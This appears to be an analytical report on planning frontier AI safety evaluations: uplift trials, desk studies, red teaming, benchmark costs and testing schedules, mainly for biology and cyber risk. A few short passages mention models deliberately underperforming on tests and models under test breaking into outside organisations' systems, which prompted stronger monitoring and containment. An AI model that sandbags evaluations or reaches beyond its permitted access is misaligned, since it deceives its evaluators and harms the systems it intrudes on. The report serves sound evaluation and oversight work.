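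The researchers then divided the tasks into smaller steps. The model group was ahead on 21 of 22 steps in the paper's count, and on 16 of 17 in Active Site's shorter summary. Both counts are weaker evidence than they appear, because anyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has also passed the first three. A few people who start well can therefore put their group ahead on several steps. A statistical model that accounted for this ordering gave a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that access to AI helped people get further.

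After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers added another analysis, which pooled all five tasks. It estimated that access to models multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore gives fairly good evidence against a threefold improvement with the models of mid-2025, but little evidence about whether there was a small improvement or none.

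The result still surprised specialists. In a companion study, experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27% of the model group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core sequence. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the respondents' forecasts of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the results. They saw each other's forecasts at the same time, which may explain part of the change. METR's post counts the internet group's success rate as a finding in its own right, because experts had disagreed about what novices can do without AI.

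### How many people a trial needs

Planners usually accept a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist. They also want 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of a chosen size. If p₁ is the success rate without the model and p₂ the rate with it, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The factor 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, where 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. For success rates of 5% and 20%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.16) / 0.0225, or about 72 people per group.

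| Success without the model | Success with the model | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 72 |
| 5% | 15% | 137 |
| 5% | 10% | 432 |
| 20% | 40% | 79 |
| 40% | 80% | 20 |

Detecting a doubling from a 5% success rate takes more than 20 times as many people as detecting a doubling from 40%. When success is rare, most participants in both groups fail, so the comparison depends on the few who succeed. Detecting a doubling takes roughly 22 successes in the control group, however rare success is, and the internet group in this trial had five.

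The trial was large enough for the success rates its planners expected. They calculated that about 75 people per group would give 90% power with a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement. With the success rate they actually found, detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 318 people per group. By the paper's calculation, the trial had 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2, here a rise from 6.6% to about 12%, so it would have missed an improvement of that size almost two times in three.

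A small pilot gives a poor estimate of a low success rate. If 5% of novices can complete a sequence, a pilot with 20 novices will have no successes more than a third of the time. The planners would then know that the task is hard, but not whether to recruit 150 people or 600.

Requiring several skills together also makes success rarer. If success at the three core tasks were independent, multiplying the separate rates would give about 2% for the model group and 1.2% for the internet group. The actual rates of success at all three were 5.2% and 6.6%, so people who succeeded at one task tended to succeed at the others. Scoring each task separately would give more successes to count, but a person who can do only one of the tasks can't make a virus.

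### When models change during a trial

Developers released four new frontier models during the trial, by METR's count. The team gave the model group two of them: GPT-5 for the last 12 of the 39 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five. Everyone in the group got each model at the same time, so the comparison with the internet group remained fair. But the result is for a changing set of models that participants could choose from, so it doesn't show what any single model contributed.

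Other researchers have had less control over such changes. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews in July and August 2025 with 16 people who had run uplift studies or were running one. The interviewees discussed 16 studies, with a median of 110 participants. One interviewee, working on a study that lasted several months, noticed that the public model it used had begun to refuse more requests after an unannounced update, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. If half the participants finish before such an update, the study compares people who used different products.

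Developers could prevent this by guaranteeing researchers access to a fixed version of the model for the length of a study. The results would then apply to a known version, but that version might be out of date by the time they appear.

It is also hard to keep control groups away from AI. An interviewee pointed out that patients in a drug trial can rarely obtain the drug on their own, whereas anyone in an internet-only group can open a chatbot. If a fifth of the control group does so and gets the full benefit, the measured difference shrinks by a fifth, and the trial needs about 56% more participants to detect it. Paskov and colleagues list several remedies, including restricted laptops, staggered schedules and letting participants admit to cheating at the end without penalty. In the laboratory trial, four of the 76 people in the internet group reported occasionally using AI tools, and excluding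 them changed none of the conclusions.

Even a well-run trial can't be repeated cheaply on the next model. The participants have learned the tasks, so the researchers have to recruit new people. They also can't simply reuse the old control group's results, because people get better at using the internet and AI. One interviewee said the same people tested six months later would perform differently because they would be more familiar with language models.

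METR's post says that adding another model is straightforward once participants have been recruited. This is true if the trial measures how much all the models together help. To measure the new model separately, the trial needs another group of similar size, which here would mean about 75 more novices, each with 156 hours of laboratory time.

### Whether staff or money is the main limit

METR's post argues that the main barrier to more of these trials is a lack of skilled people, especially those who can organise them well, and that cost matters less. It compares the trial's price with that of benchmarks, and points out that most of the cost was fixed and that several companies could share it. The post also encourages applications to Active Site, so its author has an interest in this argument, but he has rare first-hand knowledge of the work.

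The interviews give some reason to doubt it. One researcher studying AI in legal work recruited law students because practising lawyers cost too much. Paskov and colleagues describe this as a common trade-off in studies that need specialists. This trade-off will matter more if trials move from novices to trained biologists, as the post recommends.

Cost also limits the size of a trial. If 40% of the $1.9 million rose in proportion to the number of participants, a trial with 318 people per group would cost about $4.3 million. It would also need four times as many laboratory places, or several eight-week rounds. Even at $1.9 million, one trial would use almost a fifth of US CAISI's reported annual budget.

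The post is probably right that skilled organisers are harder for a large AI company to find than the money, but money may be just as scarce for a public institute or a university.

### A desk-based study with novices

A desk-based uplift study replaces the laboratory with questions, written plans or programming tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used eight sets of biology tasks, including parts of VCT and LAB-Bench. Ten people, mostly with backgrounds outside science, did the written and multiple-choice tasks over two months. Another 47 people, who had scientific training and programming experience, typically did one longer task each.

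The ten alternated between tasks with AI models and tasks with only the internet, so each served as their own control. Alternating removes much of the variation between people and lets a small group produce many comparisons. It would not work for a laboratory sequence, because someone who had learned to grow cells with a model's help could not unlearn it before a second attempt without the model. The other 47 people each worked in only one condition.

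Time limits ranged from an hour and a half for a multiple-choice question to 13 hours for the longest task. If the published participant counts cover both conditions, participants spent at most about 1,240 hours in total, based on the time limits and the numbers of tasks and participants. That is about a twentieth of the hours in the laboratory trial, and would cost about $25,000 at the same assumed wage. The team could also reuse existing benchmarks instead of writing new tasks.

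Much of the two months was due to staffing. The written tasks take about 820 hours in total and don't require waiting for cells to grow, so forty people could finish them within a working week, at about 20 hours each.

Access to models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about three and a half. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. The odds are the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, and they rose from about 1:19 to a little over 1:5. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 2.63 to 6.87, so even the low end is a large improvement.

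On VCT, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, above the virologists' 22%. The models often did better alone than with a novice, which suggests that participants failed to draw out the models' best answers or overruled correct ones. An evaluator therefore can't rely on novices to show the most a model can contribute.

The study has weaknesses besides its lack of a laboratory. Ten people supplied all the written answers, so one unusually good or careless participant could affect several of the results. Some participants had experience testing language models, which ordinary novices lack. A few found exam questions online, so the team ended one of the eight task sets early. The team also couldn't rule out that people in the control condition used AI elsewhere, though it paid most of the people doing written tasks by the hour and gave them no reward for high scores.

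### Developers' own small trials

Developers have run their own shorter uplift trials before release. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic tested how well novices could plan to acquire a biological weapon with help from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and later from the Claude 4 models. The models helped the novices notably, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. A small study can therefore affect a release, particularly if the developer is willing to act on an uncertain warning.

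Zhang and colleagues describe earlier uplift studies as shorter than their own and extremely small, with as few as 8 to 10 participants in some cases. With groups of this size, a study can detect only very large effects on a pass-or-fail task. By the sample-size formula, a study with nine people in each group could detect a rise in success from 20% to about 75%, but nothing much smaller, and the formula underestimates the rise needed when groups are this small.

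A graded plan gives more information per person than a pass or fail. If d is the difference between the groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations, each group needs about

n = 15.7 / d²

Detecting a difference of one standard deviation takes 16 people per group, and detecting half a standard deviation takes 63. Nine people per group are enough to detect a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large. A null result from a trial that small is weak evidence that there is no effect. A clear positive result deserves attention, but it probably exaggerates the effect, because only an exaggerated effect would stand out among so few people.

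Published accounts often give too little detail for outsiders to judge the trials. An interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that system cards may leave it unclear whether participants had a day or a week, and whether they took a multiple-choice exam or did intensive planning. Some of this secrecy protects dangerous details, but the number of participants and the time they had are much less sensitive. Without them, a reader can't calculate how large an effect the trial could have missed.

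### What expert red teaming saves and loses

Expert red teaming costs far less than a laboratory trial. Ten specialists who each spend two eight-hour days with a model work 160 hours in total, which would cost $24,000 at an assumed $150 an hour. If the developer updates the model, the specialists can repeat the most important conversations in an afternoon.

Specialists can notice things that a success rate would hide, such as a serious error in a model's advice or an answer to a question a novice would never think to ask. But without a control group, a specialist who reads a good answer can't tell how many novices would have found the same information on YouTube, or would have failed even with the answer.

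Experts badly misjudged how much models would help in the laboratory trial. They expected models to more than double the success rate and overestimated how well both groups would do. But they were forecasting the results of a whole trial, and someone who has spent two days reading a model's answers might be more accurate.

The four designs compare as follows.

| Design | People | Hours per person | Calendar time | What is lost against a laboratory trial |
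|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trial (Active Site) | 153 novices | Up to 156 | Eight weeks of sessions; over a year in all | – |
| Desk-based study (Zhang and colleagues) | 10 on written tasks, 47 on longer ones | About 80 on written tasks; up to 13 on a longer one | Two months for the written tasks | Manual work and learning from failed experiments |
| Developer's small trial | 8 to 10 in earlier studies | Often undisclosed | Often undisclosed | Usually manual work, and the ability to detect moderate effects |
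| Expert red teaming | 10 in the example above | 16 in the example above | Days | The control group and the novices |

### Why desk-based and laboratory results differ

The desk-based study found that models made novices about three and a half times as accurate, while the laboratory trial estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the low end of the desk-based estimate corresponds to about 2.4 times the accuracy, close to the high end of the laboratory estimate, 2.62. The choice of models doesn't explain it either, since both studies mainly used the frontier models of mid-2025.

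If a model gives the right answer in a desk-based study, a novice only has to copy it, and Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. In a laboratory, the novice still has to carry out the advice by hand and notice when something has gone wrong. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video shows the movements.

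But manual skill can't be the whole explanation. Growing cells depends heavily on technique and a trained eye, yet more than half of the internet group managed it, and it was the task on which models seemed to help most. Assembling DNA depends more on choosing the right sequences and materials. A model's knowledge should help with that, but the model group did slightly worse. The models often suggested the wrong ones. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told the Hindustan Times in *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that they would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

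When SecureBio and RAND, a research organisation, later reviewed the participants' conversations with the models, they also found frequent incorrect advice, according to the summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. An error that would lose one mark in a desk-based study can waste a week in a laboratory, and a novice may not realise that the advice was at fault.

The control groups differed too. Novices without AI got only about 5% of the desk-based answers right, which left much room for improvement. In the laboratory, novices without AI had eight weeks and unlimited attempts, and could learn from their failed experiments. Better resources may also have helped the control group in the 13-hour desk-based task, for which Zhang and colleagues gave participants the key scientific paper. Those without models scored 58% and those with them 53%, a difference that could be due to chance.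 Much of the models' usual advantage may therefore lie in finding the right information, but this evidence is weak because the team accidentally left out part of the task's instructions and some models refused to help.

Participants' skill with AI may also have contributed. The people in the laboratory had four hours of training, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model to diagnose it. Those who used the models more, or sent more images, were not measurably better at growing cells, though more practice might still help.

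These explanations lead to different predictions about newer models. Hindustan Times reports that the latest models score 55% to 61% on VCT without human help, compared with 43.8% for o3, one of the models in the laboratory trial. If wrong advice was the main problem, novices using the newer models should do better in the laboratory, especially at assembling DNA. If the main obstacles were manual skill and slow experiments, the results of a new trial would be much the same, despite the higher benchmark scores.

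## Choosing what to run in a window of one, three or four weeks

The table below compares the evaluation designs by cost, time and the question each can answer. "Est." marks an estimate, usually based on an assumed wage or token price, and "no figure" means that no figure has been published.

| Design | Fixed cost (F) | Cost per model (m) | Expert hours before the window | Expert hours inside it | Calendar time | Question it answers |
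|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated benchmark | $0.4 million for VCT (est.); $2.9 million for LAB-Bench | $240 to $1,600 in tokens (est.) | About 4,000 for VCT (est.) | A few if software grades; about 27 if a specialist does (est.) | Days | Does the model know more than earlier models, or than specialists? |
| Agentic suite | $380,000 for human baselines (est.); no figure for writing tasks | $2 to $9,500 on public suites; about $100,000 with a large token budget (est.) | About 2,500 for human baselines; no figure for writing tasks | 65 to read failed runs (est.); no figure for the rest | One to two weeks | What can the model do on its own? |
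| Expert red teaming | No figure | $24,000 for ten specialists (est.) | No figure | 160 (est.) | Days | Do specialists find dangerous help or behaviour? |
| Desk-based uplift study | No figure | $25,000 for participants (est.); no figure for staff | No figure | No figure for staff | Two months; about a week with forty people on written tasks (est.) | Do novices give better answers with the model? |
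| Laboratory uplift trial | $1.9 million in total, mostly fixed | No separate figure | Over 7,000 in all (est.) | Does not fit | Eight weeks of sessions; over a year in all | Do novices do better laboratory work with the model? |

Only the two benchmarks and the laboratory trial have a total price. For the other designs, a planner has to add up partial figures and guess the rest. Staff hours during the window have the fewest published figures, although a short evaluation runs out of them first.

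### The Frontier Model Forum's three types and their times

The Frontier Model Forum gives rough durations for two of its three types of assessment. The quickest is the relative assessment, which compares the new model with one already judged safe. Developers mostly use automated benchmarks for this and can finish within days. The comparison can support a release if the new model is weaker than an older one that needed no safeguards, or about as strong as an older one whose safeguards the developer will apply again.

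A bottleneck assessment, which concerns one specific obstacle to an attack, takes longer. If the model is close to a threshold of concern, testers need a few days to a couple of weeks after receiving it. They run automated tests, then manual ones, analyse the results, consult experts and sometimes try to improve the model's performance on the tests. Unexpected findings add time.

The Forum describes threat simulations, in which people or models act out much of an attack, as "extremely resource intensive" but doesn't say how long they take. The laboratory trial is the nearest public example, and it would be too long for even the four-week window.

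By these figures, one week is enough for a relative assessment and perhaps a quick bottleneck assessment. Three or four weeks should be enough for a bottleneck assessment with some follow-up.

The figures date from April 2025, however, and come from an industry body describing its own members' practice. Those members compete to release models, so they have an interest in short tests. Later guidance has not replaced the figures. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published that August, gives no durations. As of September 2026, the Forum's *Publications* page lists no new edition of the April report. It does list *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Forum's first report on a single field of risk, which would be useful to anyone planning a cyber evaluation.

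The figure for bottleneck assessments may also be too optimistic now. In April 2025 the Forum still treated performance well below expert level as evidence that an obstacle remained. Biology benchmarks now rarely provide such evidence, so testers need slower work with people. A planner whose model is near a threshold should therefore allow the full two weeks.

### What a benchmark and a trial cost per model

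The formula C = F/N + m gives very different results for a benchmark and a trial. For the VCT benchmark, F is about $400,000. If one run takes $1,600 in tokens and three days of one person's time at $150 an hour, m is $5,200. With five models, C is $80,000 + $5,200 = $85,200 per model, and nearly all of that pays for building the test.

METR's post doesn't give the exact fixed share of the laboratory trial's cost. If it was 60%, the fixed cost F is $1.14 million and the cost per model m is $760,000. Repeating the trial for five models would cost $228,000 + $760,000 = $988,000 per model. Testing more models makes the benchmark much cheaper per model, but the trial's average would stay above $760,000 because every repetition needs new participants.

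The benchmark isn't always cheaper than a trial. If LAB-Bench's scores settle a question for only two models, it costs at least $1.45 million per model. Two trials would cost $1.33 million each under the same assumption. A planner therefore needs to estimate N, the number of models for which the scores will settle the question, before judging which design is cheaper.

The Active Site trial produced one combined result for models from three companies, so dividing its $1.9 million cost by three doesn't give the cost of testing one model. The companies could fairly pay about $633,000 each, but none of them could use the result to show how much its own model had helped.

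Separate results for three models would require three model groups and a shared control group, or about 300 people instead of 153. If the variable cost is $380,000 per group, the trial would cost $1.14 million + 4 × $380,000 = $2.66 million, or about $890,000 per model. That is less than the cost of three separate trials, but much more than the $633,000 above.

### Spend most on the test that could change the decision

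A sensible rule for any of these windows is to screen the model with quick tests, then spend most of the remaining hours on the test whose result could change the release decision.

The Forum's advice on when to do more testing supports this. Under that advice, the decision depends on how close the model may be to a threshold and how well benchmark scores predict what the model can do in practice. A developer can accept a modest gain when the model is far from the threshold, but the same gain calls for more testing when the model is close to it.

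A planner can compare candidate tests with a rough calculation. Let q be the chance that a test's result would change the decision, L the harm that the change would prevent, and h the staff hours the test takes. The value of the test per hour is

qL/h

Suppose a screen finds a model close to its cyber threshold, far below its autonomy threshold, and so strong in biology that the developer has already chosen its strictest safeguards. A further cyber test would take 70 hours and have a 25% chance of changing the decision. An autonomy test would take 40 hours with a 2% chance, and a biology test 40 hours with a 1% chance. If the harms are equally large, an hour on the cyber test is worth about seven times as much as an hour on autonomy and 14 times as much as an hour on biology. Biology would come first only if its potential harm were more than about 14 times as large as the cyber harm. The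 team can't know these probabilities precisely, but by writing them down it has to state what it expects each test to change.

In this example, the developer's early choice of safeguards made the biology test less useful. Some developers deliberately choose safeguards early, making them strong enough for any result the tests might plausibly produce. The hours are then better spent attacking the safeguards to find out whether they work.

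An external evaluator doesn't decide whether to release the model, so it has to ask the developer before the window opens which results would change that decision. If the developer can't name any, the evaluation may still inform the public, but it is unlikely to affect the release.

Sometimes the most useful test to run is one the developer has already run. According to the Forum's guidance on third-party assessments, outsiders who repeat a developer's tests usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. Repeating a test can expose scoring errors or show that a score depends on small changes in wording. Evaluators need nearly the same version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, which outsiders often struggle to get. An evaluator with only five days should ask for them in advance.

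### Can a cheap screen miss a new kind of capability?

A benchmark can detect only the abilities it was written to measure, so a model might pass the screen and still be dangerous in a new way. For example, a model that watches a novice's hands through a camera and corrects their technique might score below older models on written biology questions, yet help with the manual work that written advice can't teach. An evaluator who relied on the screen would spend their hours elsewhere.

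The Forum advises that a qualitatively new ability may need its own assessment even if the model looks weaker on ordinary benchmarks, and that specialists should judge whether the ability changes what an attacker could do. Many developers also decide in advance that a certain size of improvement, or a certain length of time, will trigger a deeper assessment, however far the model is from the threshold. An unexpectedly low score can also trigger one, because the test may be broken or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

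The screen should therefore include more than scores. Before the first day, the evaluator can ask the developer for a list of everything the new model can do that the previous one couldn't, such as accept new types of input, use new tools or work unsupervised for longer. A specialist then goes through the list and spends some hours probing the model freely, even if the benchmark scores look reassuring.

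This makes a miss less likely but can't rule it out, because the developer may not know about an ability or the specialist may misjudge it. In April 2025, the Forum gave basic computer use as an example of an ability that might need no extra testing. Models under test have since broken into outside organisations' systems. But a team can't realistically test everything thoroughly in a few weeks, so the choice rule is still the best way to allocate most of the hours, provided that the team reserves some for open-ended probing.

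### Three schedules for a team of four

A hypothetical team of four people, each working eight hours a day, five days a week, has 160 hours in one week, 480 in three and 640 in four. Two are engineers, one is a specialist in the field being tested, and one leads the work and writes the report. They already have benchmarks and an agentic suite, and have tried both on an older model. The developer supplies a helpful-only version of the new model on the first day.

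| Work | 5 days | 15 days | 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up access and checking the environments | 16 | 24 | 24 |
| Benchmarks, including checks for refusals | 12 | 20 | 20 |
| Open-ended probing by the specialist | 16 | 24 | 24 |
| Elicitation on practice tasks | 20 | 76 | 96 |
| Running and repairing the agentic suite | 16 | 44 | 56 |
| Reading transcripts | 30 | 100 | 150 |
| One further test, chosen after the screen | 0 | 60 | 112 |
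| Reserve for a new checkpoint or broken runs | 20 | 60 | 78 |
| Writing | 30 | 72 | 80 |
| **Total hours** | **160** | **480** | **640** |

In all three schedules, reading and writing take more than a third of the hours, and the reserve takes about an eighth. A team with less experience with its own suite would need more hours for set-up and repairs.

In a five-day window, the engineers set up access on Monday, while the lead runs the benchmarks and the specialist starts probing. On Tuesday the team finishes the screen and works on elicitation. The main run starts that evening, with three attempts at each of 40 tasks, or 120 attempts. With a budget of 50 million tokens per attempt and a rate limit of 5 million tokens a minute, it finishes within 20 hours, on Wednesday afternoon. At $5 per million tokens, it costs at most $30,000. If half the attempts fail and each takes 20 minutes to read,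 the failures take 20 hours, which leaves ten hours for suspicious successes. The lead starts writing on Wednesday, and the draft is ready on Friday.

This schedule leaves out half the suite, alternative scaffolds, any new task and any study with participants. The team should keep the hardest tasks, since a stronger model will probably solve the easy ones, and those results would reveal little. If the screen points to biology instead of cyber or autonomy, the 66 hours for elicitation, running the suite and reading would be better used on open questions that the specialist grades by hand.

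If two other groups share the same access point, the main run would take up to 60 hours and finish on Friday morning, too late for the team to read the results. Cutting the token budget to 10 million would shorten it to 12 hours, but the team would have to report that a larger budget might have produced more successes.

With **fifteen days**, the team spends most of the first week on the screen, probing and elicitation, and chooses its further test by the end of that week. The main run has 78 tasks with five attempts at each. At the same token budget it can take 65 hours and cost up to $97,500, so it should start by about the eighth day, on the final checkpoint if possible. Reading 195 failed attempts takes 65 hours, and the other 35 hours allow for long transcripts and suspicious successes. In the 60 hours for a further test, the specialist could grade two runs of an open-answer test the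 size of VCT. The team still doesn't build new tasks, because it would have to write, check and debug them while running everything else.

**In twenty days**, the team can use the extra week to make 17 more attempts at each of the ten hardest tasks and run a larger further test. All 560 attempts need up to 93 hours of computing and $140,000. A small desk-based study might fit into the 112 hours for a further test. With 16 novices in each group writing plans for a harmless laboratory project, it could detect a difference of one standard deviation. Two supervisors working for three days would use 48 hours, and two people each spending an hour on each of the 32 plans would use the other 64. The study is feasible only if the team has the task, the ethical approval and the participants ready before the window opens. Otherwise, the team can use the 112 hours to write a few tasks for an ability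 that the existing suite doesn't cover.

What access to request also depends on the schedule. Charnock and colleagues suggest that querying the model, with minimal information about it, may suit a minor update. For a large jump in capability, they recommend more access, including the ability to fine-tune the model on the evaluator's own data, which gives a more reliable upper bound on what the model can do. A team with five days probably has no time to fine-tune and would get more from seeing the model's written reasoning, which helps the team distinguish refusals and apparent underperformance from real limits.

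### When to stop adding tests

Every added test takes staff time for set-up, elicitation, reading and writing, while a larger token budget mostly costs money. A team should stop adding tests once the next one would use hours set aside for reading or held in reserve, or once no plausible result would change its conclusions. In the schedules above, that happens at the end of the second day in the one-week window, at the end of the first week in the three-week window, and on about the seventh day in the four-week window.

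Whether to raise the token budget depends on how the failed attempts ended. Suppose 60 of the 390 attempts in the 15-day schedule stopped because they ran out of tokens. The measured success rate could then be up to 15 percentage points too low, and rerunning those 60 with a larger budget would improve the result more than adding a new benchmark. If nearly all the failures ended well before the limit, more tokens won't help much.

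More attempts per task help with some questions but not with others. If a suite has n tasks and k attempts at each, the standard error of its average score is

√(b/n + w/(nk))

Here b is the variance of the model's true success rate across tasks, and w is the average variance between attempts at the same task. With 78 tasks, b = 0.15 and w = 0.10, the standard error is 5.7 percentage points with one attempt per task, 4.7 with five and 4.5 with twenty. After about five attempts per task, only adding tasks would make the score noticeably more precise.

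Repeated attempts remain worthwhile for much longer when comparing two models on the same tasks. In the simplest case, where one model's success rate is higher by the same amount on every task, b drops out and the standard error of the difference is √(2w/(nk)). With the same numbers, it falls from 5.1 points with one attempt per task to 2.3 with five and 1.1 with twenty.

Repeats also matter when a single success would be alarming. If a model has a chance p of completing a task, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

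1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model succeeds on 10% of its attempts at a task (p = 10%), it has a 41% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and a 90% chance in 22. An attacker who can retry freely may not mind failing nine times out of ten. The 20-day schedule therefore concentrates its extra attempts on the ten hardest tasks instead of spreading them over the whole suite.

The team should write down these rules, and the scores that would concern it, before it sees any results. The Forum notes that some developers do this to avoid adjusting their criteria afterwards. It also warns that flaws in a test often appear only once the evaluation is running, so a rigid plan can be a mistake. As a compromise, the team can allow changes but record the date and reason for each.

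### Common planning errors and how they show

Teams most often lose time by planning as if every day in the window were a testing day. They make few attempts in the first days, while engineers wait for access or a higher rate limit, and start the main run two or three days before the deadline. Many results in the draft are then marked "preliminary". If the team agrees with the developer on a date by which the main run must start, it can spot the delay while there is still time to drop some of the planned work.

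If evaluators run too many tests and read too few transcripts, their report will list many scores without explaining the failures. A reader can check for this by asking how many failed runs the evaluators read, and how many of those failed because of a bug, a refusal or a missing tool. If the evaluators can't answer, the scores may reflect the test environment more than the model.

Teams that start their main run too early often mix results from different checkpoints. The signs are an unexplained change in a score between the first and second week, or a table that doesn't name the checkpoint behind each number.

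A team may also choose a test because it is ready to run, even though its result can't change the team's recommendation. To check for this, the lead can draft the conclusion twice before the test is run, once for a high score and once for a low one. If the recommendation is the same in both drafts, the team can postpone the test.

Squeezing an uplift trial into the window leads to a study with eight or ten participants and a finding of "no significant difference", which is weak evidence from so small a sample. Expert probing is usually a better use of the hours, and its results are less likely to be mistaken for a measurement of uplift.

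Finally, a team can treat the screen as the whole assessment. It then reports how the new model's benchmark scores compare with the previous model's, but not what the new model can do that the old one couldn't. This error is hardest to notice when the scores are reassuring, because nobody has a reason to look further.

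## Doing the slow work before or after the release window

Even the four-week schedule is too short for a laboratory trial, so developers and evaluators do much of the slow work at other times. They prepare tests on older models, run trials on a separate schedule, and add safeguards before anyone has proved that a model is dangerous. They have also begun to place evaluators inside companies for months.

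### Rehearsing on earlier models and checkpoints

An evaluator can build and debug most of a test on a model that is already public. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes running its automated and agentic test suites periodically on public systems. When a new model arrives, the staff already have scores to compare it with. Like METR, they tune prompts only on separate practice tasks, so that the final score isn't inflated.

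Developers can start evaluating a model during training. One early measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If a model in training predicts scientific papers much better than its predecessor did, the developer has a warning before ordinary benchmarks give useful results, which leaves time to plan safeguards and book specialists. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers have begun to track such measures on live dashboards, though this is not yet established practice.

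The main risk is that the final model differs from the one in the rehearsal. A team can check for this by repeating part of the suite on the final model. Suppose it ran 78 tasks on a checkpoint, with five attempts at each, and repeats 20 of them. With the token budget, price and rate limit of the earlier 15-day schedule, these 100 attempts take up to 17 hours and cost up to $25,000, compared with 65 hours and $97,500 for the whole suite. By the earlier formula for two models tested on the same tasks, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.10/100), or about 4.5 percentage points. The team would probably notice a jump of 13 points but could easily miss one of five. It would also miss any new ability that the 20 tasks don't require, such as skill with a tool that the suite doesn't include.

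Some work has to wait until after the release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound, because scaffolds and prompting methods keep improving. The AI Security Institute suggests testing again when a developer gives a released model new tools or a longer context window, or when outsiders publish a better agent framework. People can then do more with the model, even if it is the same one that passed in the release window.

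### Laboratory trials twice a year

METR's post on the Active Site trial also says that a trial for every model is infeasible. It proposes laboratory trials about twice a year, each covering several models, to check whether developers are interpreting the quick tests correctly. Developers would keep running benchmarks on every model between trials.

In a hypothetical example, the models in one trial score about 45% on a virology benchmark and give novices no measurable help. The models in the next trial score 60% and double the novices' success rate. A developer whose new model scores 58% would then have reason to add safeguards without waiting for another trial. The AI Security Institute uses studies with people in a similar way, to gauge what level of capability would be worrying. It then uses cheaper automated tests to track how close models are to that level.

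This calibration would be rough for years because two trials a year give only two data points, each with a wide margin of error. The relation between scores and uplift may also change as models gain new abilities. The AI Security Institute calls it an open scientific question how far quick tests can substitute for slower ones, and is particularly concerned about false negatives.

The evidence would also be old. Active Site published its results almost eight months after the first session. If trials started every six months and each took that long to report, the newest available result would always come from a trial that began 8 to 14 months earlier. Four frontier models came out during the eight weeks of sessions, and at that rate about 13 would come out between the start of one trial and the next. METR's post suggests that experienced teams can work faster. It also proposes a continuous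 trial when decision-makers need constant evidence, with new participants joining as new models appear. That would shorten the delay but require a permanently staffed laboratory.

Two trials a year at the Active Site price would cost $3.8 million, a small sum for a large developer. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Spread evenly, that is at least $200 million a year each, so the two trials would cost less than 2% of one partner's annual investment.

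The proposal applies only if the developer can reverse the release or tighten the safeguards afterwards. A company can do this if it runs the model on its own computers, but not if it has published the weights. Even for a reversible release, the author accepts the plan only if misuse in the meantime is unlikely and the next trial isn't too far off.

The Frontier Model Forum adds that reversibility helps mainly with risks that grow gradually, and much less with sudden, severe harm. This limits the plan considerably, since withdrawing a model can't undo an attack, and OpenAI's framework focuses most on capabilities whose harms would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

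The condition is probably easier to meet in biology than in cybersecurity. Novices in the Active Site trial needed weeks for harmless versions of the laboratory work, so an attacker who depends on a model's advice might lose access to it before finishing. A cyberattack can be over in hours, before anyone tightens the safeguards.

### Safeguards as a precaution

A developer that can't establish in time whether a model is dangerous can release it with the safeguards a dangerous model would need. OpenAI did this in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated the system as having "High" capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system had reached that level. In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches this level if it gives people with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating known biological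 or chemical threats than the tools available in 2021 did.

OpenAI's evidence included the expert probing described earlier. Firmer evidence would have required something like the Active Site trial, which was under way that month with other models and whose results came out seven months later. The null result suggests that OpenAI may have been stricter than necessary, but the trial was too small to rule out a doubling of novices' success, so even this slow method would not have established whether OpenAI was too strict.

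The Astra case in 2026 ended differently because OpenAI confirmed the "Critical" cyber rating, 25 days after its first warning. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes how the company strengthened its monitoring and containment across all stages of training on the basis of preliminary evidence. Evaluators can gather strong evidence about hacking in weeks because software can check whether an exploit works, but experiments that require growing cells take longer.

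*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. In biology, safeguards also burden scientists when they block legitimate questions. According to METR's post, early use can reduce these false alarms because developers learn from stress tests and customers' complaints.

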